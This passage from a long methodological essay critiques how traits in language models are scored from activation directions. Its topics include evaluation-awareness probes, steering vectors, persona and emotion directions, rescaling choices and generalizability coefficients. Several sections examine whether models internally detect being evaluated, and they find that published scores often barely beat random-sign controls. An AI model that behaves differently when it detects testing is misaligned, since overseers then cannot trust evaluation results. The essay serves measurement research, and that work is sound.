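The 0.9995 is less impressive than it looks because the same task text appears on both sides of the subtraction and mostly cancels. A single task text is therefore enough to recover a framing pair's direction almost exactly. The contrast prompts that Manek released vary in wording from item to item. With those prompts, the direction from a single item had a similarity of only 0.138 to the full direction, and the directions from separate halves had a similarity of 0.931 to each other.

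Most trait directions are somewhere in between. Karny and colleagues' five pairs of system prompts per trait average over some differences in wording, though one language model wrote them all. They also computed their directions from the studied model's responses, while Noël used activations from the prompts alone. Different prompts that bring out the same behavior may produce more similar directions when the directions are computed from responses, but Noël didn't test this.

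Noël attributes the disagreement between the two earlier studies to their prompts because both published correlations lie within the range of the 36 directions, but I don't think this follows.

Both studies describe a contrast set with 203 entries, apparently the same one. If so, different contrast prompts can't explain why their results disagree. They tested mostly different models, and Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous. Noël also found two prompt formats in Manek's released code, with no record of which one produced the published numbers. The axes in two released score files may also be swapped, which would change the sign of the published trend. The 36 directions show that a researcher could get either sign by choosing framings, but not that this is why the two studies disagree.

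### How much of a score belongs to the model?

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, quantifies this kind of problem. A researcher first names the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish (here, the models), and then the facets, which are the parts of the procedure that could reasonably have been different (here, the framing pair and the test items). If the researcher tests every model with every framing pair and every set of items, they can divide the variance in the scores among the models, the facets and their interactions.

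The interactions do the damage when researchers rank models. A framing pair that raises every model's score by 0.05 leaves their order intact, but one that favors small models can reverse it. The generalizability coefficient counts only the variance that can change the order as error:

Eρ² = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/kn)

Here σ²m is the variance between models, σ²mw is the variance from the interaction between models and framing pairs (Noël calls these pairs "wrappers"), σ²mi is the variance from the interaction between models and items, and σ²res is the residual variance. The score is an average over k framing pairs and n blocks of items. A coefficient near 1 means other framings and items would rank the models in nearly the same order, and researchers conventionally look for at least 0.80.

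Differences among the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8 percent of the total variance. With one framing pair and one block of items, the coefficient was 0.018.

Adding items barely raises the coefficient. As n grows, the last two terms of the denominator approach zero, but with a single framing pair σ²mw doesn't shrink, so the coefficient can't rise above 0.021. This implies that σ²mw is about 46 times σ²m. Adding framing pairs raises the coefficient much more, because k divides the largest term. With the items held at the four blocks of Noël's design, the coefficient can rise to at most 0.541, which implies that σ²mi is about 3.4 times σ²m. Putting these values back into the formula gives the third row of the table.

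| Framing pairs (k) | Blocks of items (n) | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.021 |
| 9 | 4 | About 0.14 |
| No limit | 4 | 0.541 |

Noël nevertheless suggests a minimum of about nine framing pairs, the number at which the formula reaches 0.80 if the four models differ as much as their published scores do. Those scores span 0.102, while the models' averages over all 36 framing pairs span only 0.023. Each published score comes from a single contrast set, so their spread includes the interaction between models and prompts, and nine pairs are probably too few for these models. In OLMo-2, where Noël measured larger differences between models, the formula gives ten.

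Both figures are also based on treating the 36 framing pairs as independent, although the pairs reuse the same six evaluation and six deployment framings. Accounting for this reuse lowers the full design's coefficient from 0.629 to 0.257 and raises the requirement to 56 evaluation framings.

Details that papers seldom report can also change results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published description but differed in choices such as which layers and tokens to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, a different line-ending character in the prompt file reversed the sign of a main result.

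All of these coefficients are rough, because four models are too few to estimate well how much models vary in general. The same analysis gave 0.012 for Qwen2.5 under a slightly different convention, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the theory to safety benchmarks with five models and gets a coefficient of 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The coefficient also depends on which models are included. When Noël analyzed seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparing across families with one framing pair was 0.00002. Adding the SmolLM2 family raised it to 0.640, but all SmolLM2 models are small, so the increase probably reflects size. However, in every family Noël tested separately, the interaction between models and framings was larger than the variance between models.

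Like omega, the generalizability coefficient can be high when a score measures the wrong thing. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated three language models rating short written requests. Averaging over four prompts and the three models gave a coefficient of 0.93. But Kishore had built a preference for long answers into all three models, so the preference counted as part of the signal, and only a comparison with human ratings revealed it. Averaging over many framings likewise removes what is specific to each and keeps what they share, which may not be the trait.

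### Directions with no content

The test items also differ in format. The evaluation items are mostly multiple-choice questions, and the deployment items are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, using words like "choice" to identify evaluation items and "write" to identify deployment items. A direction that responds to the format of a question will therefore score well on this test even if it has nothing to do with evaluation.

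To see how well a meaningless direction would score, Noël went back to Manek's contrast set, in which each question appears with two opposite answers. The original direction is the average difference between the activations for the two answers, aᵢ and bᵢ. For the control, Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

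This keeps the prompts and the arithmetic but removes the information about which answer meant "evaluation". The control directions reached 70 to 116 percent of Manek's published scores for the four Qwen models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the controls averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with the other.

Meaningless directions score this well because the two halves of the test set differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them a little. A random direction gets an AUROC of about 0.6 at a typical layer, and choosing the best of several dozen layers raises it further. So a published score is evidence of evaluation awareness only to the extent that it exceeds the control. With a threshold of two standard deviations above the control, one model passed with one prompt format, and two other models passed with the other. Refusal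 directions gave similar results, so the problem isn't confined to evaluation awareness.

Subtracting the control's score doesn't necessarily make the result a valid measure of the trait. When Noël did this for seven models, the generalizability coefficient rose from 0.123 to 0.484. But some models' directions scored below the control on average, so the more reliable score partly measured how far a model's direction fell below a meaningless one.

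Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the role of format in Llama-3.1-8B by training a classifier on activations from benchmark questions and chat requests. When the chat requests were rewritten as benchmark questions, the classifier labeled 94.5 percent of them as evaluation. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. When the training data included both formats for both labels, the error fell to 7.2 percent. These results are a good reason to vary the format of contrast prompts. They are weaker evidence that the improved classifier recognizes evaluation, because its conversational "evaluation" examples all came from one dialogue dataset, which it may have learned to recognize instead.

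The published correlation between score and model size held up better. Across Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models, it fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël subtracted the advantage of choosing the best layer. Noël could not run the sign-flipping control, a harder test, on these models. The evidence is weaker for Manek's main claim, that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. Resampling the test items moved the best layer across a median of 26 percent of the model's depth, and as much as 83 percent, because many layers score almost equally well.

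### Does successful steering validate a score?

Different directions can have the same effect when researchers steer with them and still give different projection scores. Successful steering with v therefore doesn't establish that projections onto v measure the trait, though researchers often take it as evidence that they do.

For small steering strengths, the effect on a model's outputs is approximately linear:

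o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The outputs o are the logits, the numbers from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. J is a matrix, the Jacobian, that gives the change in each logit per unit change in each entry of the activation. Suppose some vector v0 has no effect on the outputs, so that Jv0 = 0. Then J(v + v0) = Jv, and steering with v + v0 does the same as steering with v. But the scores, before any division by length, are

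h · (v + v0) = h · v + h · v0

and they differ by h · v0.

In the toy model from earlier, v was (3, 4, 0). If the third entry of the activation had no effect on the outputs, steering with (3, 4, 5) would have the same effect as steering with v. The activations (4, 3, 11) and (8, 0, 2) both score 24 on v, but they score 79 and 34 on (3, 4, 5). We couldn't use a steering experiment to decide which pair of scores to trust.

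Venkatesh and Kurapath make this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested it on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They added random vectors at right angles to v and had classifiers rate the steered responses. The ratings changed by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, which they consider negligible. They conclude that infinitely many directions steer equally well.

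The proof needs a nonzero vector that has exactly no effect, and there may not be one. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and a column for each entry of the activation, typically a few thousand. Because J has more rows than columns, the zero vector may be the only solution to Jv0 = 0, as Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge in an appendix. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v0 would need to have no effect on any of them.

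They argue that many directions have almost no effect in practice, and estimate that activations vary along only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, and 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 dimensions, so at least 95 percent of Llama's dimensions would have shown no variation regardless of how its activations really vary. Their estimate also measures where activations vary, rather than which changes affect the outputs. If activations hardly vary along v0, then h · v0 is nearly constant, and adding v0 to the direction shifts every score in the model by about the same amount. The order of the scores changes only if activations vary along v0 and v0 has little effect on behavior.

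Another weakness is that the random vectors in the main experiments had length one, and the paper doesn't give the length of v, which can differ a lot between traits and models. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one would leave a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, so we would expect similar behavior. But in an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath used random vectors as long as v. Adding one of these moved the logits 54 to 105 percent as much as steering with v alone had.

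Replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even more than adding one did. Geometry alone predicts this. If the random vector is at right angles to v, the two are √2 times their length apart, so if the model responded equally to all directions, adding the random vector would move the logits 1/√2, or 71 percent, as much as replacing v with it. The measured ratios were 67 to 73 percent in Qwen and 47 to 68 percent in Llama, so only the Llama figures suggest anything beyond geometry.

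Their most striking result compares two sentiment directions for Llama, one computed as the usual difference of means and the other as the direction along which activations vary most. The two had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they point in largely opposite directions, yet classifier ratings of the steered outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Weak steering would explain this more simply than equivalence. The sign of a direction of greatest variation is arbitrary, so the second vector could just as well have been reversed, and if it had a strong effect on sentiment, that would have reversed the effect. Two vectors that both have very little effect will look equivalent when compared with each other, and the paper's tables don't compare either one with the unsteered model.

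A modified version of the argument doesn't need a vector with no effect on the outputs. Researchers usually judge steering by one number, such as the average judge score. If g is the gradient of this number with respect to the activation, steering with v changes the number by about α(g · v). Adding any v0 at right angles to g doesn't affect this change. In a 4,096-dimensional space, such vectors span 4,095 dimensions. So even a strong steering result determines only the component of v along g.

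Other experiments fit this picture, including some with clear effects. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered models to admit when they had noticed a hint in the question. In the largest model, on one set of questions, vectors from four different construction methods all raised the rate of admission by 24 to 28 percentage points. They found no relationship between how well a probe could detect admissions in the activations and how well steering worked, although they compared only four kinds of hint. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five supposedly different traits, including persistence and deference. No two of them had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but steering with them affected the same general tendency to act independently.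 A researcher who tested only the persistence vector might have concluded from its effect that it measures persistence.

Consistency across the contrast set is some evidence that a direction measures the trait, but not enough. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering tends to work better when the activation differences of individual contrast pairs point the same way as the final vector. Noël's directions would score extremely well on this measure, because each can be nearly reproduced from a single task text, yet they still changed with the framing. A more informative test would be whether several directions that steer equally well rank the same responses in the same order. If they do, the choice among them matters little.

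### What emotion vectors respond to

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated part of Sofroniew and colleagues' work on emotion directions, using Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and computed directions for the same 171 emotions. Much of the original structure reappeared. The main axis of variation again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original.

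Hollowell then searched 25 million tokens of ordinary text for the token with the highest projection on each direction. For 51.5 percent of the emotions, it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word like "the". This was more common with random directions, at 66.0 percent. Very high projections seem to occur often on these tokens whatever the direction.

Many of the numbers came from anonymized names, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", so the passage was often about the right emotion even when the peak token wasn't. But the peaks were poor at distinguishing similar emotions. Eight of the ten directions in the joy family peaked on the same token, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 highest-scoring passages. The peak fell on the emotion's name in only 9 of the 148 top documents that contained it. Averages over a passage are therefore safer than readings at single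 tokens, and a difference between two closely related emotions may mean very little.

Some of the structure may come from vocabulary. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness in the model's token embeddings, the vectors it starts from before any layer has processed the context. Hollowell changed the model but kept the story prompt, the list of emotions and the writer, so the replication can't show whether different stories would have produced the same directions. They might not, since Hollowell cites a study of other open models in which the strength of the second main axis, from calm to excited emotions, depended on the texts researchers used to find it.

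## What does rescaling a projection change?

Raw projection scores have no natural unit, so many papers convert them to another scale before comparing them. Every conversion requires choosing a zero and a unit, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activations.

### Five common scales

The table shows five conversions applied to the toy model, in which v = (3, 4, 0) and the new activation (4, 3, 11) has a raw score of 4.8. The reference set is the four contrast responses, with scores of 7.2, 6.8, 2.2 and 1.8. The calibration points are the average scores of the empathetic responses (s+ = 7) and the cold ones (s− = 2).

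| Scale | Formula | Zero | One unit | Toy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-length direction | s = h · v/‖v‖ | No component along v | One unit of activation length | 4.8 |
| Mean activation norm | s / mean‖h‖ | No component along v | Length of an average activation | 0.42 |
| z-score | (s − M) / SD | Mean of the reference set (M) | Standard deviation of the reference set (SD) | 0.12 |
| Percentile | 100 × share of reference scores below s | Bottom of the reference set | One percent of the reference set | 50 |
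| Interpolation | (s − s−) / (s+ − s−) | Trait-suppressing calibration point | Distance between the calibration points | 0.56 |

Dividing the raw score by the mean activation norm changes its unit but not its zero, which still does not mean an absence of empathy. For steering, Lu and colleagues express the strength of a push relative to the mean activation norm at that layer, which they measured on a large collection of real chats. Some researchers instead divide each score by the norm of its own activation, which gives a cosine similarity and can change the order of responses. The activations (4, 3, 11) and (8, 0, 30) both score 4.8, but their cosine similarities with v are 0.40 and 0.15.

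Other papers shift the zero point but keep the unit. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the mean activation of the training set before projecting. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* puts zero halfway between the two contrast averages, so the toy activation would score 0.3. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the same midpoint and also computes d′, the gap between the two groups of contrast activations relative to their spread. A low d′ indicates that the groups overlap, which makes their averages poor calibration points.

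A one-point rise in percentile doesn't always mean the same rise in raw score. If the reference scores follow a bell curve, going from the 98th percentile to the 99th takes a slightly larger rise in raw score than going from the 50th to the 60th. A percentile also depends on which end the count starts from. Lu and colleagues report that the default Assistant's average response lies near the 25th percentile of 912,000 responses, most of them from models told to play other characters. This is surprising because they built the axis so that the Assistant would score high. On a closely related axis, the Assistant is within 3 percent of the end of the range of role averages. The low percentile would make sense if they counted down from the Assistant end.

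Of these conversions, only cosine similarity can reverse the order of two responses scored on the same direction in the same model. The others are therefore harmless if a researcher needs only that order. They start to affect conclusions when each trait or model gets its own mean, spread or calibration points.

### How the order can flip

Suppose a system prompt gets a raw score of 6 on trait A and 3 on trait B.

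| | Trait A | Trait B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 6 | 3 | A |
| Reference mean and SD | 4 and 1 | 2 and 0.25 | |
| z-score | (6 − 4)/1 = 2 | (3 − 2)/0.25 = 4 | B |
| Calibration points | 0 and 8 | 0 and 12 | |
| Interpolation | 6/8 = 0.75 | 3/12 = 0.25 | A |

The prompt can be more unusual in B than in A relative to the reference texts, as the z-scores show, and still come closer in A to what an explicit instruction produces, as the interpolated scores show.

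Each result also depends on the choice of reference texts or eliciting prompts. B's z-score is high because the reference texts hardly differ in B. With more varied texts, the standard deviation might be 1, and B's z-score would drop to 1, below A's. Likewise, a more forceful eliciting prompt for A might score 30 instead of 8, and A's interpolated score would fall to 0.2, below B's.

Rescaling also affects how changes in scores compare. If a new instruction raises both raw scores by one point, B gains four times as much as A in z-scores, but A gains more on the interpolated scale (0.125 against 0.083). We can't tell from the arithmetic whether any of these scales justifies ranking one trait above another.

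### A chatbot display with 16 trait labels

Karny and colleagues had to choose a scale for people who would never see the formulas. Their interface lets a user write a chatbot's system prompt, then shows the predicted personality as a ring of wedges, with longer wedges for stronger traits. It shows 16 labels side by side, two for each of eight trait directions (for example, "empathetic" and "unempathetic").

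To set the scale, they asked Claude Haiku for system prompts that would express each trait, or its opposite, "at the highest degree possible". They got five prompts for each end at each of five lengths, from one to five sentences, or 50 prompts per trait. They then used the highest and lowest scores among these prompts as limits:

displayed score = s / s_max if s is positive, and s / |s_min| if s is negative

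A score of 0.3 on the empathy direction appears as 0.3 for "empathetic" and 0 for "unempathetic", and −0.3 appears the other way round.

This procedure keeps the raw zero point, which is arbitrary, and uses it to choose between the two labels. In the toy model, even the cold responses would be labeled empathetic. The scale also changes at zero. With a maximum of 8 and a minimum of −2, a rise from −1 to 0 moves the displayed score by 0.5, while a rise from 0 to 1 moves it by 0.125.

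The limits depend on a few extreme prompts. Shorter prompts got scores of greater magnitude, so they probably set many of the limits, and a user who expressed the same idea in more words would see shorter wedges. Karny and colleagues suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but this doesn't fit their procedure, which uses only the score at the last token.

Karny and colleagues tested the interface with 80 people, who designed a chatbot for emotional support. Before seeing any scores, participants rated from 0 to 10 where their prompt would fall between the two ends of each trait. The researchers converted these ratings to the display's scale and compared the average ratings with the average scores, leaving out "toxic" because no prompt activated it. The averages differed significantly for 11 of the other 15 labels. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging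 and honest than the scores indicated, and much less serious.

Nearly all of the misjudgment could depend on the scale. For any label where both averages are above zero, some divisor would make them equal, and the misjudgment would disappear. Participants had no way of knowing that a full wedge meant the highest score among Claude Haiku's prompts.

The choice of zero also matters. Participants overestimated "funny", "casual" and "honest" and underestimated their opposites, "serious", "formal" and "sycophantic". Each pair is two ends of one direction, so a misplaced zero on three directions would produce all six errors. The 11 results are therefore not 11 independent pieces of evidence.

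The correlations between predictions and scores are more robust, because dividing a label's scores by a constant doesn't change its correlation. The correlations were positive for all 15 labels, and 0.68 for empathy, so people could tell fairly well which prompts would score higher. It is much less clear whether they were too optimistic, and Karny and colleagues add that their coarse rating scale may have made the predictions look too extreme.

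The study also treated the projection scores as the truth, without checking them against what the chatbots then wrote. One anecdote supports the display. A participant reported that it showed honesty as a low priority despite an explicit request for honesty, and that the chatbot then presented false information. Participants who saw the display reported somewhat more trust in their chatbot afterwards than those who didn't (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but they were no more confident that they could predict its behavior.

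### Interpolating between two prompts

Ma and colleagues score models on the Big Five personality traits using a more careful scale. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), uses one prompt that elicits a trait, one that suppresses it and one that is neutral. It finds where the responses to the neutral prompt fall between the responses to the other two in activation space, then converts that position to a judge's scale from 0 to 100.

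Let h+, h− and h0 be the average activations for the eliciting, suppressing and neutral prompts, and let v = h+ − h−. The position of the neutral responses is

c = ((h0 − h−) · v) / (v · v)

which is 0 at the suppressing average and 1 at the eliciting average. GPT-4.1-mini rates the responses to those two prompts, giving average judge scores J+ and J−. The final score is

PVNI = J− + c(J+ − J−)

If the neutral average in the toy model were (4, 3, 11), c would be 14/25 = 0.56. With judge scores of 90 and 10, the PVNI score would be 10 + 0.56 × 80 = 54.8.

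This deals with an important part of the comparability problem. In the factor model, the score is τ + λθ, and substituting that into the formula for c gives

c = (θ0 − θ−) / (θ+ − θ−)

The intercept and loading cancel if each model's values stay the same under all three prompts, so two models can differ in both and still get the same c. The score then depends only on the trait level that each prompt produces. If one model responds more strongly to the eliciting prompt, its θ+ is higher and its c is lower, even if the two models are equally extraverted by default. The judge scores are meant to correct for this.

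The correction works if the judge's ratings are a linear function of the trait, a + bθ, with the same a and b for every model. The PVNI score then equals a + bθ0, which is exactly the rating the judge would give the neutral responses. So there is an obvious check, which is to have a judge rate freely written answers directly. Ma and colleagues include this method, which they call open-ended elicitation, along with two personality questionnaires. Here are the results for extraversion, with standard deviations across ten versions of the questions:

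| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 | Llama |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | Llama |
| Open-ended judging | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | Qwen |
| PVNI | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 | Llama |

PVNI is by far the most stable method here, but it ranks Llama and Qwen in the opposite order from open-ended judging. Noise from the wording doesn't explain the reversal. If the ten versions of the questions are independent, the gap between the models is about four standard errors for open-ended judging and nine in the other direction for PVNI. The reversal also appears when Ma and colleagues reword the role instructions instead of the questions. Conscientiousness shows a smaller reversal, with Llama scoring higher under open-ended judging (97.7 to 90.5) and Qwen slightly higher under PVNI (87.6 to 86.6).

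So either at least one of the methods is wrong about which model is more extraverted, or they measure different things under the same name. The results from both questionnaires agree with PVNI, but this is weak support because Sühr and colleagues raise doubts about giving human questionnaires to language models.

The gain in stability is also uneven. For agreeableness in Qwen, PVNI has a standard deviation of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for open-ended judging. Some of the stability probably comes from the design, because responses to strong instructions tend to get ratings near the ends of the judge's scale, where they have little room to vary. Clipping c to between 0 and 1 can also remove variation. If three versions of the questions gave 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, all three would become 1. A model whose neutral responses go well beyond its responses to the eliciting prompt would also get the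 same score as one whose neutral responses only match them.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores can reflect the judge's preferences, and say their main claim is lower variance across prompts. They also warn that the neutral responses may not lie on the line between the other two, for example if a trait has a curved effect on activations. They say that clipping and averaging reduce the problem but don't guarantee good calibration.

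The paper tries to prove that persona prompts change activations approximately linearly, but its central lemma has the same formula as one of the proof's starting assumptions. The proof therefore gives no independent reason to trust the interpolation.

### Why two calibration points cannot test a scale

If a researcher rescales a projection so that the suppressing prompt scores 0 and the eliciting prompt scores 1, both will fit perfectly whatever happens in between, because a straight line passes through any two points. Suppose the rescaled score is the square of the trait level. It is still right at 0 and 1, but a response with half the trait scores 0.25. To detect this error, the researcher needs a calibration point between the two ends.

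Testing whether the scale is linear takes at least a third prompt, one that asks for a moderate amount of the trait. A score near 0.5 is some evidence that it is. If the score is 0.25, either the scale is not linear or the prompt produced less than half of the trait. Independent evidence of how strong the trait is in the responses helps distinguish the two.

In Karny and colleagues' test with five levels of intensity, the intended level explained more than half of the variance in scores for every trait except hallucination. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the layer. They also don't test whether scores rise by equal amounts from level to level. If the scores at levels 1 to 5 were 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, a straight line would still account for 96 percent of the variance, even though the last step is three times the size of the first. A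 better test would compare the average score at each level with the line, using the variation among the five prompts at that level to judge whether the deviations are larger than expected by chance.

Graded steering tests the link between projection and behavior. Zeng and colleagues steered each of their 53 traits at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 and classified how the model's expression of the trait responded. Each step raises the projection at the steered layer by the same known amount, so an uneven rise in judge scores would show that the relationship isn't linear. PVNI assumes it is linear between its calibration points. The test is limited because strong steering can produce activations that ordinary prompts never do.

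### When a few entries dominate the score

All the conversions so far start from a finished projection score, so changing its zero point or unit won't help if the wrong entries of the activation dominate the dot product.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports single entries of the activation vector that are thousands of times larger than the rest. The paper uses "activation" for one entry instead of the whole vector. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. These large entries appear in a few fixed positions of the vector and only at certain tokens, which in LLaMA2-7B are the starting token and the first full stop or line break. In some other models, such as Mixtral-8x7B, the large entries also appear at words like "and" and "of".

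Massive entries vary little relative to their size. Across 100 texts, the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6 percent. That is still far more variation than in most other entries, which have standard deviations of around 0.5. Suppose a direction of length one gives the massive entry a weight of 0.01, less than the typical 1/64 in a space with 4,096 dimensions. At a token where the entry occurs, it adds about 25.6 to the score, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If the other 4,095 entries vary independently, together they contribute a standard deviation of only about 0.5, so the massive entry would account for almost 90 percent of the variance in the score.

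The constant part acts like an intercept, so subtracting a reference mean removes it but leaves the variable part. That variation seems to matter little to the model's performance. Sun and colleagues fixed the massive entries at their average values with almost no effect on performance, whereas setting them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text. In the example, most of the differences between scores would come from this variation.

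How much massive entries affect a projection depends on where researchers read the activation. In LLaMA2-13B, massive entries occur only at the starting token, so an average over the response avoids them. In a model that has them at punctuation, a reading at a final full stop could include one. Averaging over the response would reduce its effect but make the result depend on response length. A single value of 2,557 adds about 26 to that entry's average over 100 tokens and about 13 over 200.

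Later layers also give these entries less weight than a dot product does. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) examined the matrices through which layers take in the residual stream in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The effect was strongest for the attention value matrices, where the typical massive entry had between a quarter and a half of the average squared weight, even in the layer where its weight was lowest. Almost every massive entry got less weight than almost every other entry, but the reduction seems milder than the paper's description of layers as systematically ignoring massive entries.

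Entries like these distort cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four older models and found that one to five "rogue dimensions" often determined which words looked similar. When they removed one of the 768 entries in layer 11 of BERT, the similarities computed from the rest explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the original similarities. Yet these dimensions did not dominate the models' predictions. Rogue dimensions might also partly explain why activations for different personas can have similarities as high as 0.99.

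Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing, which means subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, build a similar correction into the direction itself. They compare the ratings that eight models give their own states, such as how happy they are, with projection scores for those states. To compute a direction, they take the usual difference of averages and divide each entry i by its variance within the two sets of responses:

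vᵢ ∝ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ) / ½(Var⁺ᵢ + Var⁻ᵢ)

They then scale the result to length one. The full procedure is close to standardizing the activations before building the direction and projecting, because standardizing divides each entry by its standard deviation once in the direction and once in the activation.

The correction was essential for the Gemma 3 models, where a single entry holds a large share of the variance. Without it, the gap between texts written to express opposite states, such as sad and happy, disappeared or reversed over whole ranges of layers. When the gap reverses, sad texts score as happier than happy ones.

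Unlike the conversions in the table, dividing by variance changes the direction, so it can change how responses rank on a single trait in a single model. In the toy model, suppose the three entries have variances of 1, 16 and 1. The direction (3, 4, 0) becomes (3, 0.25, 0), which is 48 degrees away. On the original direction, the activation (0, 7, 11) scores 5.6 and (4, 3, 11) scores 4.8. On the new direction, they score 0.6 and 4.2.

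Martorell and Bianchi's directions also worked for steering. A judge model that saw pairs of responses steered in opposite directions picked the intended one 63 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model and the state. But Martorell and Bianchi estimated the variances from only 20 to 24 responses per side, so an entry that happened to vary little in those responses gets extra weight.

Dividing each entry separately also misses variation spread over many entries. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the truth direction accounted for 1.0 percent of the variance in activations on one task, while the most variable direction at right angles to it accounted for 32.6 percent. If the two vary independently, tilting the truth direction 10 degrees toward the other would make half the variance in its scores come from something other than truth.

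## Can two traits be ranked against each other in one model?

Comparing two traits in a single response avoids some of the problems with comparing prompts, because both scores come from the same activation and therefore the same model, layer and wording. But the two trait directions still have no common unit. Whether a ranking makes sense depends on the claim it is meant to support.

### Amount, position and effect

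Someone who calls a reply "more empathetic than formal" could mean that it contains more empathy than formality. To support this, they need a unit that both traits share, just as dollars let us compare spending on rent and food. They could also mean that the reply is further above the usual level in empathy than in formality. For this they need a reference set that represents the usual level, from which they can compute z-scores or percentiles. Or they could mean that empathy has a stronger effect on what the model does. To test this, they need an experiment that changes both traits by comparable amounts and measures the same outcome.

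These claims can lead to different rankings. If a customer-service chatbot is polite in every reply and slightly sarcastic in one, that reply is still more polite than sarcastic, but its sarcasm is more unusual than its politeness.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) ranks the Big Five traits by effect, comparing task performance under high and low settings of each trait. Openness and extraversion had the largest impact, at about 12 percent each, and neuroticism had the smallest, at 4 percent. These figures share a unit, but comparing them assumes that "high" and "low" are equally far apart for every trait. The ranking also depends on how effect is measured. Agreeableness had a larger impact than conscientiousness (8.1 against 6.3 percent), but the effect of conscientiousness was more consistent in direction across models and tasks (88 against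 74 percent).

None of this shows how open or agreeable a model is. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that Big Five directions were useful for detecting personality, but their steering effects depended strongly on context. Explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering.

### Norm-referenced profiles and ipsative scores

Psychologists have long compared traits within one person, for example to tell whether a student is more interested in science or art. *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) uses Raymond Cattell's terms for three kinds of score. Raw scores don't depend on any other scores, normative scores depend on how other people scored, and ipsative scores depend on the same person's scores on other traits.

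Clemans illustrates the difference with ten invented graduate students. One scored 500 on an exam and has a grade average of 2.5, and we can't tell from these raw scores alone which result is better. The group's mean exam score is 500, with a standard deviation of 129, and its mean grade average is 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.54. The student is average on the exam and more than one standard deviation below average in grades, so the exam is the better result relative to this group.

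A profile of z-scores on several trait directions supports the same kind of conclusion, and is probably the most defensible way to rank traits at present. It can't support claims about amounts. Z-scoring also treats all traits as equally variable, which discards real differences in how much they vary. Thomson, quoted by Clemans, described this assumption of equal variability as "in a sense a confession of ignorance".

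Scores are ipsative if they add up to the same total for everyone. Forced-choice questionnaires usually produce such scores, because people rank statements such as "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail", and conventional scoring gives out the same number of points however they rank them. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) points out that nobody can then score high on everything. A group of scientists, for example, may get a low aesthetic score only because their theoretical score is so high.

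Ipsative scores can therefore rank traits within a person but not people on a trait. When Clemans converts the invented scores to ipsative form, a student who scored 600 on the exam gets 23.5, while the student who scored 500 gets 29.2. The student with 600 did even better on other measures, which lowers their ipsative exam score. Ipsative scores also depend on which traits are in the set. Dropping one of the four measures changed the scores on the other three so much that the old and new versions correlated at only 0.71, 0.68 and 0.34.

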